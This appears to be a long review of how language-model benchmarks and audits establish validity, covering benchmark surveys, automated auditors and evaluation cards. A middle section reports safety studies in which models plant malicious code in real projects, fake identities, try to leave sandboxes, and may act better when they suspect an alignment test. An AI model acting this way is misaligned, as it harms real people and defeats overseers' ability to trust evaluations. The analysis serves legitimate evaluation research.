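Here *f* is the model's level of the ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark score depends on it, and *e* is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If scores and ability both have a variance of 1 and the errors *e* are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λs. For example, λs of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72.

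Benchmark scores often correlate highly across language models, because a large new model usually beats a small old one at almost everything. It is therefore harder to show that a benchmark is distinct from tests of other skills than to show that it correlates with tests of the same skill. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.90, a mathematics test and a coding test correlate at 0.85, and all three correlate at 0.90 with general ability. Holding general ability constant leaves a correlation of (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.47, between the mathematics tests, but only 0.21 between mathematics and coding. The raw correlations are similar, and only the adjusted ones suggest that the mathematics tests share something specific to them.

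The fourth kind of evidence is whether the score predicts results outside the test. For coding benchmarks, an obvious outcome is whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. METR tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

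After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't complete the task, and others were just badly written. The agents had only one attempt, though, while a human programmer would revise a patch after the first review. The study is good evidence that passing patches are often not ready to merge, but it doesn't show that the agents were unable to produce mergeable ones.

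### What 445 benchmarks reported

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined how often builders of language-model benchmarks supply this kind of evidence. The researchers screened the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts read the remaining 445 articles. The experts recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure and how its builders chose and scored the tasks.

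Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models, and 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means choosing tasks because they were easy to get. Reusing a school mathematics exam is a typical example. If the exam forbids calculators, its writers will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The review makes eight recommendations. Builders should define what they want to measure, measure that and as little else as possible, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and show why the score supports the claim.

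The experts could code only what the articles reported, so a low count may partly reflect poor reporting. A benchmark can also be useful without a written argument that it measures what its name suggests, but anyone who adopts one of these benchmarks will often have to make that argument themselves. Because the sample came from conference papers, the review provides little evidence about the private tests that laboratories and governments use for safety decisions.

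### Easy questions, asked more than once

The right name for a score also depends on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 86%.

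The first figure is the models' accuracy on these questions, and the second is closer to reliability. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would be right five times running on 86% of the questions (0.97⁵). If it always failed the same 3%, it would still be right five times running on 97%. The drop means that many of the failures occur on only some attempts at a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

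Neither figure measures how often models fail at simple questions in daily use, because the builders started from known failures. "Common sense" would also be a doubtful name, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Someone choosing a model for text alone would learn more from the scores on the text questions than from the total.

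### Knowing what is harmful and acting on it

A genuine success in an ability test shows that the model can do at least that task. Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence, because the claim is about what the model would do outside the test.

A model's answers about harm can be a poor guide to its actions, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. In long runs, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model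 continue for 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about its situation.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

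Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap. Still, nearly all of these models could score well on a questionnaire about harm. The questionnaire would fairly test whether they recognise harm, but calling the result "safety" would be misleading.

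### Why Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic had a similar problem interpreting its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

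Anthropic took each tool output from the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package and showed it, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also used *resampling*: restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, with some of the text changed, to see whether it acts differently. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with the text changed to include signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation,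 weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

The model stopped using its original route only when it was told bluntly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the runs. When a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time, but when the reminder was three turns old, it stopped 40% of the time.

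Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and an operator's note cut it to zero. A score that counted only harmful actions would not distinguish the two models, although different warnings stopped them.

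These experiments have weaknesses, since the replays start from transcripts that already contain some of the behaviour under study and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates, which seems right, and its argument relies mainly on those differences.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. None had combined a security exercise, mixed signals about whether the setting was real, and a task with no intended solution within its scope. In Messick's terms, the tests left out part of the construct. Anthropic has since added exercises of this kind but expects that other gaps remain.

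### Two readings of the simulations

In the new exercises, an AI auditor simulates the outside world and tries to draw out bad behaviour while the model under test works on a security task that it can solve only by going out of scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did at least one of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into another party's system. A second set of tasks measured attempts to escape a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming work.

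Järviniemi and colleagues built a similar test with 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge. Their strictest measure is whether the model then tries to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
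|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

All three measures could be called "recklessness", and Mythos 5 did worse than the two newer models on all of them. The results have little else in common. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than any other model, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. Opus 5's rate is 31% in one laboratory's security test and 1% in the other's. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rules, since Anthropic counts a fake identity as severe harm, while the AISI figure requires an attempt to deliver malicious code. But a reader who saw only one of these figures would form a very different idea of the model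 than a reader who saw only the other.

Identical scores can mean different things. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% on the AISI measure. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly described the attack in its reasoning as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to open an account. A more capable model might get past those obstacles, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attempt delivery, in 7% and 32% of runs.

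Anthropic's figures of 31% and 33% are also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The models may have inferred this from evidence, such as "human" messages that another AI had obviously written, and attacked because they knew nobody would be hurt. The figures would then overstate the danger to real people. Or, because the task was impossible, the models may have accepted any conclusion that let them continue, and this one happened to be true. Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was false. A test in a simulated setting can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models would correctly say that the setting was simulated in either case.

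It helps to split the rate in two:

harmful runs = (share in which the model decides that the setting is fake) × (share of those in which it then does harm)

Anthropic reports that the newer models improved on both. Suppose a model took the setting for fake 60% of the time and did harm in 50% of those cases, for a score of 30%. A more convincing simulation might lower the first value to 10% and the score to 5%, although the model would be just as willing to do harm in a setting it took for fake. The risk in real use depends on how often a model mistakes a real setting for a fake one. This does happen. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. That advice is sensible after the incidents of 2026, but the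 31% figure still doesn't predict how often a model would do harm in real use.

Replays of the real incidents partly avoid the problem, because the evidence in the transcript came from the real internet. When the replay started after Mythos 5 had committed to its upload, Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself 23% of the time. But Opus 5's improvement doesn't extend to every situation. In the transcript where a research model had started to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

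### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated from its suspicion that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These suspicions can distort a score in opposite directions. A model may attack more often than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are fake, and less often if it thinks evaluators are judging its conduct.

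The second suspicion, that the test is one of alignment, has become very common. Mythos 5's reasoning raised this possibility in only 2% of runs in the AISI scenarios, but the rate was much higher for later Anthropic models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

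A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the 96% doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. But at that rate, a test of 300 runs would give evaluators only 12 without stated suspicion to compare with the rest. If the model did nothing wrong in those 12, its true rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing could still be as high as 22% (0.78¹² is about 5%). The 12 might also differ in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

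Counts from written reasoning can also be too low. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Mythos 5 raised the subject in 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked what the evaluation was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of cases. The question revealed that there was an evaluation, so 45% may overstate how often the model had noticed unprompted.

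There is some evidence that the suspicion changes behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that inserting this awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the awareness themselves, though the models tested were from 2025.

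Evaluators have responded by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it may not be able to tell how well these changes have worked.

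The research group Redwood Research argues that if models can often tell they are being audited and hide their misalignment in response, auditors should not expect to catch even a thoroughly misaligned model. Redwood suggests measuring how good models are at evading detection and using the result to decide how much to trust an alignment assessment. A clean result would be more convincing from a model that is bad at hiding misalignment.

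### Why did the newer models behave better?

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of AISI's July incident. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

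Anthropic had presented some of its evidence in September. It ran each model five times through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each averaged under 2. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to 1.7 late in that stage. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

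Replays of the July incident provide similar evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

AISI objects that the later Anthropic models that did little or nothing wrong in the 100 scenarios were also much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation. From reading transcripts, the researchers think this suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in their replays, since models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. The reasons the newer models gave for holding back don't rule this out, because a model holding back only to pass the test would also write that the attack was out of scope.

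The two positions, "may have contributed" and "cannot rule out", can both be true. Anthropic's training experiment is the best evidence that training can change how a model reasons in these situations. But its held-out test was also a simulation, and the extra training may have made the model better at recognising such tests. AISI is therefore right not to attribute the whole fall, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors, to better alignment.

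An experiment like Apollo's could narrow the disagreement. Researchers would rerun the same scenarios on Mythos 5 and a newer model after suppressing each model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the newer model still attacked much less often, the case that better training explains its low scores would be far stronger. If its attack rate rose close to Mythos 5's, the low scores had mostly measured its ability to recognise a test.

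## How far can the audits themselves be trusted?

Audits have found most of the known faults in benchmarks, but an audit is also a measurement, and it can miss real faults or flag sound tasks as faulty. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the auditor finds, and *precision* is the share of reported faults that are real.

An auditor's precision, the share of the tasks it flags that are actually faulty, depends on how many faulty tasks the benchmark contains, so a figure measured on a benchmark with many faults doesn't apply to one with few. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, it flags 160 faulty tasks and 40 sound ones, so its precision is 80%. If only 50 are faulty, it flags 40 faulty tasks and about 48 sound ones, so its precision falls to about 45%.

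### How to check an auditor

The cleanest way to measure an auditor's recall is to plant faults and count how many the auditor catches, because the researchers know which faults they planted. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The contract checker for simulated tools missed most of the faults that researchers planted to test it.

Faults that a benchmark's maintainers have already repaired are more realistic, but the list of repairs is rarely complete, so a finding that isn't on it may be a false alarm or a new discovery. Experts can also judge the auditor's findings one by one, which measures precision but doesn't show how many faults the auditor missed. Finally, someone can run the disputed case, for example by giving the grader a correct solution that the auditor expects it to reject. This method leaves the least room for opinion but takes the most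 work per fault.

BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit, two tools published in April and May 2026, were checked mainly against known faults and expert judgement, and neither team planted faults to see whether its tool would find them.

### BenchGuard

BenchGuard, a tool by Tu and colleagues, gives a language model each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment description. The model looks for contradictions among these four and assigns each one to one of 14 types, grouped by which of the four is at fault. It has to merge two findings if one repair would fix both.

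On ScienceAgentBench, the tool's findings led to 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed, which is strong evidence that those faults are real. But the list is poor evidence of recall, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, because it came from the auditing process itself. They report that the best single model found 83% of the 12, a figure that partly measures how well one model agrees with others.

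BIXBench is a better test because experts had revised 17 of the 50 tasks, for 24 separate reasons. The best single model identified 13 of the 24, and five models together identified 20. Another model judged whether each finding matched an expert's reason, and the total of 20 fell to 19 with one alternative judge and 17 with another. Phylo, a company where four of the paper's six authors work, published the revised set, although the paper states that the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

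Combining five models also produces many findings to check. The models reported 383 findings on the 50 tasks, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert revision. The researchers sorted the other 272 in under an hour and judged 24 of them, from only five tasks, to be concrete contradictions. The remaining 248, about two thirds of all the findings, were complaints with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had or didn't need. Keeping only the faults that at least three models identified would leave fewer findings to check, but it would also reduce the number of expert revisions found from 20 to 11.

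Some of the contradictions are hard to dismiss. One reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models detected this problem, which the experts had missed. In another task, the grader removes the minus sign from an answer before checking it.

ScienceAgentBench's builders have since released a repaired version, and scores moved in both directions. The small model Qwen3-8B rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while a further-trained version of it fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure. The fall could mean that some repairs stopped wrong work from passing, but changes this small could also be noise.

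### Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One AI agent collects the files for each task. A second, Claude Opus 4.7, opens them, looks for faults in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, and cites a file as evidence for each fault. A fault is minor if a competent developer could overcome it with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise could.

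In static mode the auditor reads only the task's files, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. In trajectory mode it also reads transcripts and test results. The static audit reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks.

The best check on these findings comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers repaired 21 relevant faults without seeing the audit. In trajectory mode, the auditor identified 14 of these faults exactly and 3 partly. Human reviewers also examined 56 major findings from static mode and confirmed 73% exactly, or 91% counting partial matches. Of 25 trajectory-mode findings on SWE-bench Verified, they confirmed 92% exactly.

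These results are good, but the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in the medical or safety groups, where the audit's numbers are most alarming. The auditor reported major faults in more than 40% of tasks in those groups, and it flagged 195 of 200 tasks on one medical benchmark, ClinBench. Those 195 tasks may share one real fault, or the agent that collected the files may have assembled the wrong ones.

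Static mode also flagged only about half of the major faults that trajectory mode found. Wang and colleagues treat this overlap as support for the cheaper mode, but an auditor who reads only the files may still miss many major faults.

Audits of the same coding benchmarks give very different totals:

| Audit | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Share of SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major faults | 4% | 12% |
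| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major or minor faults | 11% | 31% |
| OpenAI | At least 16% | 27% (agents) or 34% (engineers) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, overspecified tasks only | 23% | 35% |

All of these audits estimate a higher share of broken tasks in Pro than in Verified, but their estimates for Verified differ by a factor of more than five. Much of that difference comes from how each auditor distinguishes a fault from an acceptable gap, so a percentage of "broken" tasks means little without the auditor's definition of "broken".

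An audit's reliability also depends on the type of fault. The static audit found no major faults in tau2-bench's 114 telecom tasks, although the contract checker had found a tool there that adds data to suspended phone lines. Both results can be right, because Auto Benchmark Audit mainly compares the instruction with the tests and doesn't systematically check whether each tool does what its description says.

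### The task's fault or the agent's mistake

When an agent fails a task, an auditor has to decide whether the agent or the task is at fault. Under Wang and colleagues' rubric, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, without the tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task is at fault. If the prompt is clear and the agent misread it, made a coding error or ran out of time because of a poor strategy, the agent is at fault. A task is not at fault merely for being hard, or for having a vague prompt that any specialist would read the same way.

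The five developers are a good test for unfairly strict graders but a poor one for lenient graders, because a grader that accepts everything would accept all five solutions. The rubric lists overly broad tests as a fault, so the auditor can still report them, but the rubric's central question doesn't prompt the auditor to look for them.

One disputed case comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office tasks. The agent has to fill in a spreadsheet about 20 AI models, including a source for each. The instructions rank official websites and news posts first, official code repositories second, and research papers third, and say that the agent must use the highest-ranked type of source that exists. The grader compares each source with a fixed list of addresses and requires every row to match.

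For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the auditor found that the listed address was one user's personal copy of the code. An agent that followed the instructions would cite an official page and fail. This looks like a major fault under the five-developer test, because nobody could guess that address from the prompt. But the human reviewer disagreed, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

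Running the grader once on a sheet with accepted answers in 19 rows and an official page in the last could settle most of this. If the grader rejected the sheet, it would be failing work that follows the instructions, whatever the reviewer thought. If it passed the sheet, the auditor would have misread the code. Only whether the page counted as official would still need human judgement.

### Auditing only the failures

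An auditor with limited time will naturally start with the tasks that models fail. This finds false rejections but misses false acceptances, and it biases any score computed after the faulty tasks are removed.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks. The graders work correctly on 80 tasks, reject every solution on 10, and accept every solution on the other 10. Each agent's true solve rate is the same in all three groups. The auditor looks only at tasks that every agent failed, and removes the 10 whose graders reject every solution.

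| Agent | True success rate | Original score | Score without the 10 impossible tasks | Score without all 20 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 64% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 26% | 29% | 20% |

Every score rises because each agent keeps all its passes while the number of tasks shrinks. For B and C, the "cleaned" score is further from the truth than the original. Removing 10 sound tasks that nobody had solved would have produced the same rise, so higher scores after an audit don't show that the auditor was right.

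Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboard scores without the flagged tasks. The scores of the two leading agents on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when all flagged tasks were removed, and to 84.1% when only those with major flags were removed. The researchers checked whether the auditor was just flagging tasks the agent had failed, and found that it also flagged many the agent had passed. That is reassuring, but a better test would be to remove equally hard tasks that the auditor had not flagged and compare the rise in scores.

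The changes in rank are less dramatic than they look. One agent climbed eight places and another fell eight, but they had started only two points apart, a gap that chance can produce between single runs.

Readers can also overlook how an audit chose its tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were flawed, but OpenAI found that rate only among the 138 tasks it chose because its o3 model struggled with them.

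An auditor can reduce this bias by mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks into the review without telling reviewers which tasks were flagged. OpenAI's closer review of SWE-Bench Pro left out 445 unflagged tasks. If reviewers had examined 60 of them at random and found no faults, fewer than 5% of the 445 would probably be faulty (0.95⁶⁰ is about 4.6%). The same sample would show how often reviewers call an apparently sound task broken.

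### Finding bad tasks from many models' answers

Some researchers look for bad tasks before reading them. If weak models usually match the answer key on a question and strong models usually don't, the key may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. If a benchmark measures one ability, a model that does well on one question should tend to do well on the others, so the correlations between questions should not be negative. The test flags questions that correlate negatively with others.

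Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% had real flaws. One question about the price of ice cream was graded so that "$7" passed and "$7.00" failed, even though the prices in the question had two decimal places. In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a seven as a three.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more detailed model of how answers depend on ability. The probability that a model agrees with the answer key is:

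*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The value *c* is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the key, and *d* is the chance that an extremely strong one does. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flag the question if the second version fits better, which means that agreement with the key falls as ability rises.

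The audit covered 114 models and about 21,000 questions. Of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to labels that GPT-5.4 produced from several strong models' judgements. Those labels aren't independent evidence, because the audit method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key.

The same labels allow a rough estimate of recall. The method flagged 874 questions, and about 710 of them (81%) had a wrong key or no single best answer. Of the roughly 18,300 questions it analysed but didn't flag, about 550 (3%) had such a problem. The method therefore found a little over half of the bad questions.

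Statistical audits can't detect some faults. If every model passes a task because its grader is too lenient, there is no variation to correlate. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions that all the generative models answered identically. A test that requires an unstated detail may also look sound if stronger models are better at guessing it. Conversely, a fair question with a tempting wrong answer can look faulty. Reviewers can use the statistics to decide which questions to check first, but they still have to read the questions to judge whether they are faulty.

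The method also needs many different models. Land and Bikel's precision for the top 100 questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes the results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, but many agents on that benchmark's leaderboard run on the same few models, so the number of independent systems is smaller.

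### Auditors with something to gain

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, because contamination can make rival models look better than they are. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit of SWE-Bench Pro came out as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. But that audit forced OpenAI to withdraw its own recommendation of the benchmark, which does not obviously benefit the company. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions.

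Datacurve had a more obvious interest in criticising Pro, because it was launching a rival benchmark. Scale, in turn, has reason to defend Pro. In its description of the benchmark, Scale Labs says earlier builders made their tests too simple by removing ambiguous problems. This is a fair point about realism, since real bug reports are often vague. But a vague request is justified only if the grader accepts every reasonable reading of it, and OpenAI's main complaint was that many of Pro's graders don't. Scale defended ambiguous problems before the July audit, so its argument isn't a reply to the audit. The second version of Pro, published in September, is a more useful response because outsiders can compare its tasks with those in the first.

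Other builders have answered more directly. ScienceAgentBench's builders confirmed all 12 faults. BenchGuard reported 114 likely faults in ProgramBench, whose maintainers had confirmed some and were still reviewing the rest when Tu and colleagues published. An admission is strong evidence because it goes against the builder's interest, while a denial or silence proves much less.

The most convincing evidence is the kind that anyone can check, even if a competitor found it. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, is what kind of place a painting was made for. The answer key gives a royal palace, which is wrong because the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco in Florence. For a disputed grader, the equivalent evidence is a solution that anyone can run, together with the line of the instruction that it follows or breaks.

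Disputes about what a prompt "reasonably" implies are harder to settle this way. But an auditor could replace the five imaginary developers with five real ones, chosen by neither side, who write solutions without seeing the tests. Hiring them would be too expensive for 34,000 tasks, but not for the few dozen that decide a ranking.

A laboratory's interest in its own scores could also lead it to misuse a sound audit by removing only the flagged tasks that its model fails. Wang and colleagues mention this risk when they explain why they publish the evidence for every finding. Finalizing the list of excluded tasks before anyone sees the new model's results would prevent this.

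## What records should come with a benchmark?

Auditors spend much of their time reconstructing facts that a benchmark's builder once knew, such as which pull request a hidden test came from. A builder who records these facts saves every later user that work. Other facts, such as who paid for the tasks or which developer saw them first, can't be reconstructed from the files.

A benchmark's records should include each task's source, which shows whether the answer is already public, and its licence, which determines whether later users may copy the task or publish a repaired version. They should also identify who wrote and reviewed the tasks and what the reviewers had to look for, because the word "Verified" in a title doesn't reveal this. The records should also describe what the builder discarded, because that limits what the score describes. OpenAI dropped tasks with vague descriptions when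 it built SWE-bench Verified, so a score on that benchmark describes how a model handles bug reports that are clearer than usual.

The record should also list the claims the score is meant to support, the faults the builder knows of, and a number for each version. It should include the names of anyone who funded the benchmark or saw it early. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI at first prevented this disclosure for FrontierMath.

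### From datasheets to evaluation cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating limits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed something similar for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions about why somebody created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. It also states who funded the work, who maintains the dataset, and whether a list of errors exists. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that researchers were increasingly releasing datasheets and similar documents with their data.

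A benchmark has parts that a dataset lacks, most importantly a grader. *BetterBench* (2024) rated 24 benchmarks against 46 practices, including defining the metrics, giving their formulas, and documenting the benchmark in a standard form. On documentation, a benchmark got 0 points for no standard form, 5 or 10 for a partial effort, and 15 for a complete form. A builder could therefore get full points for documentation even if nobody had checked the form's entries.

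Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *BenchmarkCards*, designed a form specifically for language-model benchmarks. They generated draft cards from published papers and asked the benchmarks' authors to correct them. Unlike a datasheet, the form has fields for how to compute and interpret a score, but it omits the version, maintainer, corrections and funder, which a datasheet covers.

Later formats document results as well as benchmarks. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short summary to accompany an evaluation report. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire with five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment. Its developers tried it on tests of image recognition, programming and conversation.

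Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that combines existing descriptions of benchmarks, results of runs and facts about models, rather than asking people to fill in another form. The descriptions still use Sokol's 2024 card format, but a language model generated them from papers and code repositories.

### A card for SWE-bench Verified

The table fills in the main fields of Sokol's form for SWE-bench Verified. The last two rows are additions.

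| Field | What the published record gives | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A more reliable measure of AI coding ability than SWE-bench | |
| Source | Issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects | |
| Data licensing | Each project's own open-source licence | |
| Size | 500 tasks, chosen from 1,699 that developers screened | |
| Annotation | Three of 93 developers rated each task for vague wording and unfair tests | A rating of whether the tests accept wrong solutions |
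| Methods | Hidden tests from the original pull request | Whether the agent should have internet access |
| Baseline results | 33.2% for GPT-4o | |
| Limitations | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited; contamination | Which tasks are faulty, apart from a few examples |
| Out-of-scope uses | Comparing the strongest models, since February 2026 | |
| Version | The maintainers have removed later project history from the containers | A change of name to distinguish old containers from new ones |
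| Funding and early access | OpenAI selected the tasks and tests its own models on them; the fixes were already public | |

The most damaging omission is a list of the faulty tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding but not a label for each task. Anyone who wants a score on only the sound tasks therefore has to repeat the audit, and the later audits disagree about how many tasks are faulty.

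A completed field can also be uninformative. For BBQ, a test of social bias in answers to questions, the example card by Sokol and colleagues lists "Deploying models without addressing biases" as an out-of-scope use. This advice about models doesn't identify a misuse of the benchmark. It would be more useful to warn that a good score doesn't prove a model has no social biases, since BBQ, according to the same card, covers only certain kinds of bias, in US English.

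### What surveys found

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications and report that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was created. Documentation often explains at length how to use the data but omits its shortcomings. The review also cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, of which only four provided scripts for replicating the results and at most ten (42%) repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance. In a separate survey of 445 benchmarks, 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The two surveys applied different criteria, but prominent benchmarks may also be better documented than average.

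Reuel and colleagues examined 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in their 28-field form, the equivalent of three fields. This low figure may reflect how little the database had collected rather than how little the builders had written. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a generated card, so the database had no card from which to take a description of the other 424. Those 424 are two thirds of the total, so the median benchmark is probably one of them.

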